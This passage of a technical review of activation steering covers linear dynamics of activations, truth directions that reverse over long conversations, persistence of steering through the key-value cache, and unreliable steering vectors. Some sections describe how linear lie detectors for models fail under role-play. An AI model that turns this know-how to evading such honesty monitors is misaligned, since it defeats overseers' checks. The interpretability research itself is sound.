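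The theory adds a description of how activations change over time. It also distinguishes between reading a concept and steering it. In the example, the subject coordinate $h_1$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and $h_2 - 1.25\,h_1$ is one with eigenvalue 0.5. Changing the first without disturbing the second requires a push along (1, 1.25), the Koopman mode for 0.9. The eigenfunction corresponds to the reading direction and the mode to the steering vector, and here they are 51 degrees apart. This steering vector avoids side effects on quantities that decay at other rates, whereas Park and colleagues' avoids side effects on other concepts at the next word.

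The theory also gives a way to measure how far a set of concepts is from closed. In Chowdhury and colleagues' framework, the model loses the part of a feature that the chosen observables don't capture. If the best linear forecast of a concept's next value has a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, the model retains 64 per cent of the variance and loses the other 36 per cent.

Linear dynamics could explain why concepts appear as directions only with an extra hypothesis, for example that training favours features whose future values are easy to compute from their present ones. This is plausible for recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from each step to the next. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) fits Koopman matrices to such sequences of hidden states. Transformers may benefit less from such features, because attention can retrieve a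 concept from earlier tokens whenever it is needed. One could test the hypothesis by fitting $A$ to unsteered text and checking whether it predicts readings along concept directions better than readings along random directions with the same variance.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Steering a long text with one vector relies on the concept keeping its direction as the text grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "Yes" correct for half of them, and appended both possible answers to each question in turn. From the activation at the answer token, they trained a linear classifier to tell factual answers from false ones. The training questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel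 through a vacuum. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and false answers, the margin is

$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the order has reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues first trained a classifier on questions with no earlier conversation. It failed an easy test in which a user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation gave two examples of inverted answers. The margin on new questions then turned negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The classifier might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it on data that included opposite-day examples, labelled by whether the answers were true.

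They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it expounds the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Margins for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", they became negative. The model's own answers moved in a similar way:

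| Questions | Conversation | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Generic facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The reversal appeared about a third of the way up the network, where factuality first became readable, and persisted through the later layers. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any. The evidence comes from few conversations, and only the opposite-day test was repeated on another model family, where Qwen3 14B showed the same result.

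These results rule out a simple linear model across tokens. Suppose a state $z$, lifted or not, followed $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_{t+1}$, where $u_{t+1}$ stands for the newly added token. After a given question, "Yes" and "No" start from the same $z_t$, so the resulting states differ by $B(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$, whatever the question or conversation. Any linear reading would then be higher for "Yes" than for "No" by the same amount $d$. Since "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, the $+d$ and $-d$ contributions cancel and the margin is always zero. Such a model could not represent the factuality of an answer, let alone its reversal. The new token has to multiply the state, as in a bilinear model or one with a separate matrix for each token.

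Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a different direction, which they fitted at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "Yes" less likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. The same vector thus had opposite effects at two points in the chakras conversation, but the experiment does not show that the reversal of the factuality direction caused this.

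### Did the direction change its meaning?

The reversals may mean that the direction represented truth at first and something else later. Or the direction may have tracked something else all along, such as what the character the model is playing would assert. This coincides with the truth when the character is an ordinary assistant. Training on opposite-day examples would not have separated the two, since an assistant playing that game still knows the right answers.

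Several of Lampinen and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. The margin barely moved after the model told a science-fiction story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. It partly recovered when the model criticised its own claims about chakras in a final turn. A permanent change in what the direction means should not depend so closely on who is speaking. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play interpretation.

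How truth directions arise may also matter. Lampinen and colleagues mention a theory that they arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A direction learned this way could measure how well a claim fits the surrounding text, so a false claim about chakras could score highly in a conversation with many similar claims.

More direct evidence comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, half from a plain assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing linear truth detectors they tried could not tell true from false answers when both followed the same character's instructions. The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicted with one other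 property at a time:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **The character's belief.** The instructions state that "Nora" believes 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

Every existing detector failed at least one test. A new linear detector, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall. So there seems to be a fixed direction that tracks truth through role-play, and the older detectors had learned something correlated with it. But the characters gave one-sentence answers, so the new detector might still fail after a long conversation like the one about chakras.

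Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report conflicting results in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and scored false statements that each figure would have believed, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on these scores, and further training on the character's answers raised them by only 0.05. Role-play did have some effect, because falsehoods that the figure would have believed scored higher than comparable ones that the figure would have rejected. But the scores came nowhere near a full reversal, even when they put the statements in the model's own turn. The two studies differ in model, topic and length of conversation, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

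Sturgeon and colleagues also found a case where the truth direction moved. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful material can make a model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. After such training, Llama's truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. But this shift came from changing the weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

The distinction matters for steering. If a vector tracks the wrong concept, better examples could produce one that works throughout the text, but no fixed vector will work throughout if the meaning of a direction shifts with context. Training a new classifier on activations from late in a conversation would help to tell which is happening. If one direction separated true from false answers both early and late, the fixed-direction account would be right for that conversation.

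### Methods that ignore the order of tokens

Common tools for finding concept directions cannot detect shifts of this kind, because they treat every token separately. A sparse autoencoder's training objective adds up one error and one penalty per token, so shuffling the tokens would not change it. *Priors in Time* shows that this amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent and that each token needs about the same number of features. Real activations, however, are strongly correlated across the tokens of a text.

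The alternative it proposes, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. It computes the first using attention over earlier tokens and describes the remainder with a sparse autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, this reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The first part accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, compared with about 65 per cent for the second. Much of an activation is therefore a large, slowly changing background. The paper calls this part predictable, but computing it requires the current activation, as does computing the paper's projection onto earlier activations.

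In chat transcripts, the slow part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, which neither the fast part nor ordinary sparse autoencoders did. This is relevant to Lampinen and colleagues' results because a classifier trained without regard to time could easily mix information about the speaker with information about whether a statement is true.

*Priors in Time* includes one small test that changes the slow part rather than reading it. The model read a long sequence of words that followed a hidden map of which words could come next, and the researchers replaced the last token's representation with that of another word on the map. Edits based on the slow part shifted the model's predictions to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words, while edits based on the other representations did so for none. The paper leaves interventions during generation to future work.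 The split also suits some layers better than others, since in Llama the slow part no longer dominated at about four fifths of the network's depth.

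## How long does the effect of a steering push last?

A single push changes only one token's activation at the layer where the software adds it. It can affect later tokens only through the key-value cache or the text. In experiments that kept the text fixed, isolated pushes left little trace in the cache, while changes to many cache entries had large effects. A linear model with a single decay rate cannot describe both cases.

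### Two routes to the next token

Suppose the software adds a steering vector to the activation of "chased" after layer 6 of GPT-2-small's twelve layers. The effect then spreads as follows:

1. Layers 7 to 12 process a changed activation for "chased".
2. These layers write changed keys and values to the cache, which make up half of the 18,432 numbers stored for the token. The keys and values from layers 1 to 6 stay the same.
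3. The logits change, and the next token may change with them.
4. If the next token is still "cat", its activations up to layer 6 are the same as without the push. From layer 7 on, attention reads the changed keys and values, so the activations of "cat" begin to differ.

At the pushed layer, the effect therefore lasts exactly one token unless the text changes. This holds for a push of any size at any layer, if the software pushes at only one layer. If it pushes at two layers, the lower push can change cache entries that later activations at the upper layer depend on.

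Within the pushed token, the vector can persist through many layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer of a Qwen or Llama model and subtracted the same vector at a later layer, leaving all other changes in place. In all 14 cases, this removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest subtraction layer that left much of the effect ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. So the effect depended on the vector itself through most of the network, and the layers between the addition and the subtraction computed their keys and values from activations that still contained it.

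### A model with one decay rate

The simplest linear model of persistence across tokens follows a single number. Let $s_t$ be the alignment of the activation with the steering direction at step $t$, relative to its average level without steering. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the software pushes at that step and 0 if it does not. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \varphi\,s_t + g\,m_t.$$

The number $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, and $g$ is the amount a push adds. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (*Right Token, Right Time*, 2026) use this model, with added random noise, to analyse a feedback controller. They measure alignment in standard deviations of its normal variation.

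After a single push, the alignment is $g$ at the next step, then $\varphi g$, then $\varphi^2 g$. Any shift in alignment therefore shrinks to $\varphi^k$ of its size over $k$ further steps. If the software pushes at every step, the contributions add up. After $k$ steps, the total is

$$g\left(1 + \varphi + \dots + \varphi^{k-1}\right) = g\,\frac{1-\varphi^k}{1-\varphi},$$

which approaches $g/(1-\varphi)$. With $g = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 0.8$, the steady shift is 2.5 standard deviations, and the effect of a single push halves every 3 tokens. With $\varphi = 0.98$, the steady shift is 25 and the half-life is 34 tokens. A shift of 25 standard deviations would be far outside the range of ordinary activations, where there is little reason to expect a linear rule to hold.

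Small errors in $\varphi$ matter most when it is close to 1:

| $\varphi$ | Half-life in tokens | Shift after 50 pushes | Steady shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.81 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.97 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 19.7 | 50.0 |

An error of 0.01 in $\varphi$ changes the steady shift by about 5 per cent when $\varphi = 0.8$, but can double it when $\varphi = 0.98$. An estimate of 0.98 from one 500-token text has a standard error of about 0.009, so errors of this size are likely. The one-step score would not reveal them, because the best possible $R^2$ is $\varphi^2$, which only rises from 0.94 to 0.98 as $\varphi$ goes from 0.97 to 0.99. A 50-token steering test would also understate the differences that appear later.

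A $\varphi$ fitted to unsteered text can be close to 1 merely because the text stays on one subject, regardless of what a push would do. The layer at which alignment is measured also matters. Eshraghi and colleagues measure it at the layer they push, where a push can raise the next token's alignment only by changing which token comes next, so $g$ depends on how often the push changes that token.

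### What the reset measurements show

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment...*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a push one token later. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer as a terse emergency nurse and pushed its activations towards another persona, an anxious graduate of a coding course. At every step, a controller compared the activation at layer 28 of 32 with the average activation for the graduate persona and pushed towards that average at layer 24 or 28.

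Write $h_t^{\text{pre}}$ and $h_t^{\text{post}}$ for the activation at the pushed layer before and after the push. The reset ratio is

$$R_t = \frac{\left\|h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{post}}\right\|}{\left\|h_t^{\text{post}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}\right\|}.$$

The denominator is the size of the push, and the numerator is the size of the change from the pushed activation to the next token's activation. Sun and colleagues also measured the cosine between that change and the direction of the graduate persona. A ratio near 1 with a cosine near −1 means that the next activation has moved back by about the amount of the push. They tested a strong controller in three settings and a weaker one in a fourth, with five texts each:

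| Controller and layer | Size of push | $R$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, layer 28, lower limit | 17.8 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Strong, layer 28, higher limit | 35.5 | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| Strong, layer 24 | 21.8 | 0.99 | −0.92 |
| Weak, layer 28 | 4.0 | 1.64 | −0.40 |

The architecture would produce a ratio near 1 even if the model's dynamics did not counteract the push. The next token's activation at the pushed layer never contained the push, so the activation along the push direction falls by about the size of the push from one token to the next. Sun and colleagues instead interpret the ratio as a restoring force, with the model's own dynamics cancelling each push.

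The weaker controller fits this explanation. With a 2-kilogram suitcase, the differences between people would dominate the readings. Let $n$ be the typical distance between successive activations without the pushes, and $f$ the size of the push. If the two point in unrelated directions,

$$R \approx \sqrt{1 + n^2/f^2}.$$

The weak controller's ratio of 1.64 gives $n \approx 5.2$. With the same $n$, the formula predicts ratios of 1.04, 1.01 and 1.03 for the strong controller's three settings, close to the measured 1.00, 0.98 and 0.99. So the same amount of ordinary variation between tokens roughly explains all four results.

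In another test, the researchers limited each token's attention to the latest generated token, or to the system prompt alone. The text degraded and then became gibberish, but $R$ stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. This result is also consistent with the ratio not depending on what the cache carries forward.

Sun and colleagues leave open whether early and middle layers behave alike. They should at the pushed layer itself. If the text stays the same, the push doesn't affect that layer's next activation, whatever its depth, so $R$ should be near 1 whenever the push is much larger than the ordinary variation. The difference would appear in the layers above. A push at layer 28 can alter only the last few layers' cache entries, whereas one at layer 10 can alter those of about two thirds of the network, so testing late layers gives a push little opportunity to persist.

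Steering can still work after a full reset, because the software can push again at the next step. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues added a fixed vector at layer 28 at every step. At strength 2, the model wrote fluently as the graduate, and at strength 4 it repeated words. By contrast, texts under the strong controller kept much of the nurse's vocabulary even with larger pushes. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the two set-ups used different push directions, push sizes, sampling methods and text lengths. The pilot also produced only one text per setting, and the researchers kept just the first 120 characters of each.

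### How much the cache carries

Replaying the same text with and without a push separates the push's effect through the cache from its effect through the text. Vitenko (2026) did this on a large scale in *VERS* with Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model. At every paragraph break, Vitenko added a steering vector with the same norm as the activation. The vector was meant to make the model continue its solution instead of starting to check it with a word such as "Wait".

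Vitenko ran 789 answers written under this steering, 1.93 million tokens in total, through the model twice, once with the pushes and once without. About 1 per cent of the tokens came directly after a push, and the pushes multiplied the probability of these tokens by a median factor of 793. The pushes could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and the median factor for those was 1.00. The factor was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1 per cent of these other tokens and exceeded 10 for only 30.

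The cache therefore carried very little of the push's effect here. Comparing logits would have been more sensitive, though, because many tokens in a maths solution are probably almost certain, so their probabilities hardly change.

In a separate test, the effect of steering showed no sign of fading or building up over a long answer. Among paragraphs 6 to 10, 41.8 per cent of unsteered ones began with an expression of doubt, compared with 0.4 per cent of steered ones. Among paragraphs 31 to 50, the figures were 46.8 and 0 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Each push seems to have acted on the start of the next paragraph, and the software applied another at the following paragraph break.

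Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, pushed Llama-3.1-8B once, at layer 16, while feeding it a prepared text. The push clearly affected all four higher layers measured in the same generation step. At the next step, Morise measured only layer 16, using a four-token window that still included the pushed token. After allowing for this overlap, Morise judged that little of the effect carried over. However, because the tokens were the same with and without the push, no effect can carry over at layer 16. Measuring layers 20 to 31 at the next step would have tested whether the cache carried the effect.

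Larger changes to the cache have much larger effects. Sun and colleagues ran the nurse and graduate prompts on the same sequence of tokens. At each step, they replaced the nurse run's keys and values at layers 9 to 20 with those from the graduate run. They then scored the layer-28 activation by its distances from the two personas' averages, with a positive score meaning that the graduate's average was closer. The score was +3.60, compared with +3.83 in an earlier experiment where the replacement cache came from the graduate's own text, so most of the shift did not depend on importing that text.

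Replacing the keys and values at layers 1 to 8 instead left the activation closer to the nurse, with a score of −1.09. A push at an early layer would also change the keys and values of every layer above it, so this result does not show that early pushes fade faster.

### When effects build up

Pushing every generated token can gradually fill the cache with altered entries. Suppose the prompt has 100 unpushed tokens and attention is spread equally over all tokens. The pushed tokens receive 9 per cent of the attention after 10 generated tokens, 50 per cent after 100 and 90 per cent after 900. Their influence grows for hundreds of tokens before levelling off, even though the activation at the pushed layer resets at every step.

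If the software pushes only the last prompt token and attention is spread equally, that token's share of attention falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent over the same 900 tokens. In the one-variable model with $\varphi = 0.98$, the effect would shrink to about a hundred-millionth of its original size. Real attention is far from equal, and a token that later tokens attend to strongly could keep its influence for longer.

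In a conversation, the altered entries also remain from one reply to the next. According to Sun and colleagues, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a cause of failure in multi-turn dialogue. The paper calls it cache contamination and proposes a different form of steering that acts on attention to restore coherence. Vitenko found that effects did not add up, but the two results need not conflict. Vitenko suggests the reason may be that the software pushed only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens in a steered answer.

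Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that repeated pushes compound through layers and generation steps, which makes the result sensitive to steering strength. Their alternative changes the cache once. They compare prompts whose worked examples contain reasoning steps with prompts whose examples contain only answers, and average the differences in the keys and values at the last token. After the model has read a new prompt, the software adds these differences to one token's cache entries at every layer:

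$$K_\ell' = K_\ell + c_K S_{K,\ell}, \qquad V_\ell' = V_\ell + c_V S_{V,\ell}.$$

Here $S_{K,\ell}$ and $S_{V,\ell}$ are the average differences at layer $\ell$, and $c_K$ and $c_V$ set the strengths. Later layers do not process these stored entries, so changing one layer's entries does not alter another layer's entries for the same token, but every later token can still attend to the changed entries.

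Belitsky and colleagues tested cache steering on six small models and four reasoning benchmarks, using greedy decoding. It outperformed the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations and ordinary activation steering in 19. Some gains were substantial, such as Llama-3.2-3B's rise from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on science questions, but the same model fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on grade-school maths.

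These scores show that a single change can be enough, but not how long its effect through the cache lasts, because once an answer has begun with a reasoning step, the text itself makes another more likely. Testing the argument about compounding would require measuring how the effects of repeated pushes grow, which the benchmarks do not do.

### Pushing only at the start

Steering only a few tokens can influence text long after the steering ends. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On five tasks, including sentiment, politeness and refusal of harmful requests, this often kept much of the control of full steering while doing less damage to general ability.

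In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" after a single push and continued with a refusal. The text already written could easily have sustained that effect. In two other tasks, which required a particular format for the final answer to a maths problem, a push before the reasoning still affected the answer's format. If the reasoning took 500 tokens, the one-variable model with $\varphi = 0.98$ would predict that only 0.004 per cent of the effect remained.

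The cache could carry such an effect if the final tokens attended to the pushed prompt token, or the push could change the early reasoning in a way that later affects the format. Zhu and Zhu do not identify the mechanism. Replaying the same reasoning without the push and comparing the logits just before the answer would measure the cache's contribution.

Zhu and Zhu also show how a strong push at one token can stand in for weak pushes at many. If attention weights do not change, pushes of strength $\lambda$ at a set of tokens $S$ have the same combined effect on an attention output as one push at token $j$ with strength

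$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. With equal weights, 128 pushes of strength 0.1 would match one of strength 12.8. In OLMo 3 7B, an open research model, the strength given by the formula produced the closest match among those tested. But matching an attention output does not guarantee the same behaviour, because repeated pushes also change the tokens' own later layers.

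Another option is to reduce the strength over time. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, uses

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k},$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial strength and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast it falls. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. In practice this is close to steering only the first few tokens. A strong constant push made Gemma-2-2B write "Since Since Since", and schedules that fell more slowly, with $k = 1$ or 2, also gave worse results on maths problems.

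Xie's results suggest that steering had most of its effect through the text. On grade-school maths, steering raised the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that contained the correct number from 22.4 to 52.2 per cent. Adding the word "to" after the question instead raised it to 51.6 per cent. For Gemma-2-2B, the share was 18.9 per cent with steering and 18.4 per cent with "Since" added. If a push mainly selects a useful first word, it would not need to persist in the activations.

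Zhu and Zhu compared their short pushes to pushes that decay linearly or exponentially, and to two methods that adapt the strength during generation. The longer schedules sometimes gave stronger control, but they did not consistently improve both control and general ability.

A push sometimes works better when it starts later. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, used directions for verb tense and aspect to change sentences as a model copied them. When Llama-3.1-8B copied "It is snowing.", pushing towards the past just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Pushing at the verb token left the sentence in the present, because the model had already written "is". Pushing at every step produced "It was a day", which is in the past tense but no longer mentions snow.

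The same study contains a small example of the cache passing the effect of a push to later tokens. Pushing all the verb tokens in the prompt also produced "It was snowing.", although the software pushed none of the generated tokens. Pushing only the last verb token had no effect, perhaps because the other verb token still carried the present tense. Prompt pushes did not work on a second task, in which the model had to convert sentences to another tense. This part of the study covered only two tenses and three examples per task.

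### Combining fast and slow decay

The reset measurements apply to the pushed layer, where activations return to normal as soon as the push ends if the text stays the same. A short push can still have lasting effects because changed cache entries at higher layers can keep influencing later tokens, and a changed token remains in the text.

A linear model can represent some of this if it has more than one eigenvalue. Suppose a push has an initial effect of 1 at some higher layer, and its effect after $k$ tokens is

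$$0.95 \times 0.1^k + 0.05 \times 0.999^k.$$

The effect falls to 0.145 after one token but is still 0.03 after 500. A one-variable model fitted to the first drop would have $\varphi = 0.145$ and predict an effect of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ after ten tokens. The small remaining effect could matter if two tokens are almost equally likely at a decisive point.

Fitting such a model requires measurements at many delays after a push. An experimenter could push once, replay a fixed text and record the higher layers after 1, 10, 100 and 500 tokens. Letting the language model generate freely after the same push would then show how much the resulting changes in the text add to the effect. Vitenko's replay comes closest to this experiment, but it combines many pushes and reports the later tokens together rather than by their distance from a push.

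Some responses to steering do not fit a fixed set of decay rates. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that the models sometimes corrected themselves while the push continued, with remarks such as "wait, that's not right". Llama-3.3-70B did so explicitly in 3.8 per cent of cases, and the smaller models less often. The on-topic text after a correction did not fully explain why the model stayed on topic. In the one-variable model, random noise could briefly cancel the shift, but the constant push would soon restore it.

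## Why does the same steering vector work on some inputs and fail on others?

A steering vector with a clear average effect can still shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on a large minority of inputs. Much of this variation appears in the first prediction after steering, before steering can act through generated text. Some newer methods steer along curves or compute a separate adjustment for each token, and their results help show which explanations of the failures are plausible.

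### Inputs that steer backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed measurements in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed a mean-difference vector for each of 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most covering a single trait such as short-sightedness. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21, adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt. For each question, they measured how much the logit difference in favour of the trait-matching answer rose per unit of steering strength, and called this slope the question's steerability.

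A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Negative slopes occurred for every behaviour, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had them. In some datasets, including the one on short-sightedness, the slopes formed two separate clusters.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. In many datasets, a vector worked better when the matching answer was labelled "A" than when it was labelled "B", or the reverse. Such a bias can make steering fail on half of the inputs even if the vector has the same effects on every input. Suppose a vector always raises the logit of the matching answer by 1 and the logit of "A" by 2. The logit difference between the matching answer and the other answer then rises by 3 when "A" is the matching answer and falls by 1 when "B" is.

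Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, which should have cancelled any preference for a letter. But the preference remained, and its direction differed between datasets. The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

Some behaviours are also easier to steer than others. The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Datasets that were easy to steer usually remained so when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability with and without these instructions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

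### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun looked for the cause in the training activations used to compute the vectors, using 36 datasets from the same collection and the same Llama model. On average, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of a dataset's test questions, though the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work badly on.

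One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each training pair's difference and the steering vector. The other is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along it, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations, the separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}.$$

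If the groups average 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give $d' = 4$ and hardly any overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give $d' = 1$ and heavy overlap. Datasets with higher agreement or better separation had larger average effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite effect.

The individual differences agreed only modestly even in the most steerable datasets, where they were on average about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

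A behaviour can have a direction even when agreement is low. Suppose each difference is the sum of a behaviour component of length 1 and a letter component of length 2 at right angles to it. The letter component points one way for "A" and the opposite way for "B". With balanced labels, the letter components cancel and the steering vector is the behaviour component, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the steering vector.

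High agreement between the training differences doesn't guarantee reliability either. Braun also computed vectors from prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. These differences agreed much more closely, probably because every pair contained similar instructions, but the vectors were no more reliable. They may have been at a disadvantage because all the tests used the original question format. Braun describes the link between agreement and reliability as a correlation, and this comparison is a reason not to treat agreement as the cause.

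In a less steerable dataset, Braun also found that the positive and negative activations overlapped along the steering vector but separated completely along a direction chosen by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for telling groups apart. This is little evidence that a better linear direction exists, because Braun chose and checked that direction on the same 1,000 activations. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, so some linear rule would almost certainly separate the groups even if the labels were random.

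*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a different predictor, which is how often the correct next token already has the highest score when the model's output matrix is applied to activations at an earlier layer. In five models, across 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, the highest frequency at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

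The same measurement helps explain why steering fails at particular layers. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards factual answers had no effect at the middle layer, where the last matrix never ranked the correct token first. A small trained network could recover most of the answers from that layer, so the information was present. Billa attributes the gap to nonlinear encoding, but the answers might also lie along directions that the last matrix doesn't map to the correct tokens. The predictor compares families of prompts and layers, so it doesn't explain why two questions in the same family respond differently to steering.

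### Steering along a curve

Some concepts form curves in activation space, such as the circle of weekdays described earlier. Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, so it is not close to any day. A vector's effect also depends on the activation it is added to. The vector from Monday to Tuesday points forward in the week when added to Monday, but when added to Friday it points back along the circle, towards Thursday.

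Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following such curves improves steering. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They fitted the curves as follows:

1. Record the activations at layer 28 and reduce them to the 64 directions along which they vary most.
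2. Average the activations of all questions that share an answer, giving one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through these points.

A similar curve through the model's output probabilities described its normal answers. The researchers then replaced the activation with 50 successive points between two answers, along either the spline or a straight line. Probability moved smoothly from each day to the next along the spline, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

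To compare the two, they measured how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's normal answers over the whole path:

| Concept | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average. In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs pass through the normal sequence of answers. The paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than the straight lines were, although the search covered only 32 of the directions used to fit the curve.

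This experiment does little to explain why steering works on some inputs and fails on others. The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so a straight push of the right length also reaches the target, and the curve is better only at the points in between. The experiment also replaces the activation, which gives every prompt the same new value, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector to activations that already differ between prompts.

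In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. The researchers computed a steering vector from the average activation at a mean of 300 to the average at 700, then added half of it to activations at 300, aiming for a mean of 500. The mean moved, but the predictions also spread out far more than intended. Steering along a spline through the average activations kept the standard deviation close to 100.

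The task does not require a curve. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the log probability of each number is linear in the mean, apart from a term that is the same for every number and that the softmax removes. Averaging the exact logits for means of 300 and 700 would therefore give the logits for a mean of 500 with the same spread. Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, where only a rescaling and one matrix remain before the logits, so the extra spread must come from the rescaling or from logits that depart from the exact formula. The model may give too much probability to numbers far from the mean, which would widen the averaged distribution.

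The study also tested steering along directions from linear classifiers trained to recognise the mean. A single direction again widened the spread of predictions. A direction that changed gradually with the target mean kept the spread nearly constant, but only between about 300 and 500. The study covers only numerical tasks, and a suitable continuous scale is harder to find for a trait such as honesty.

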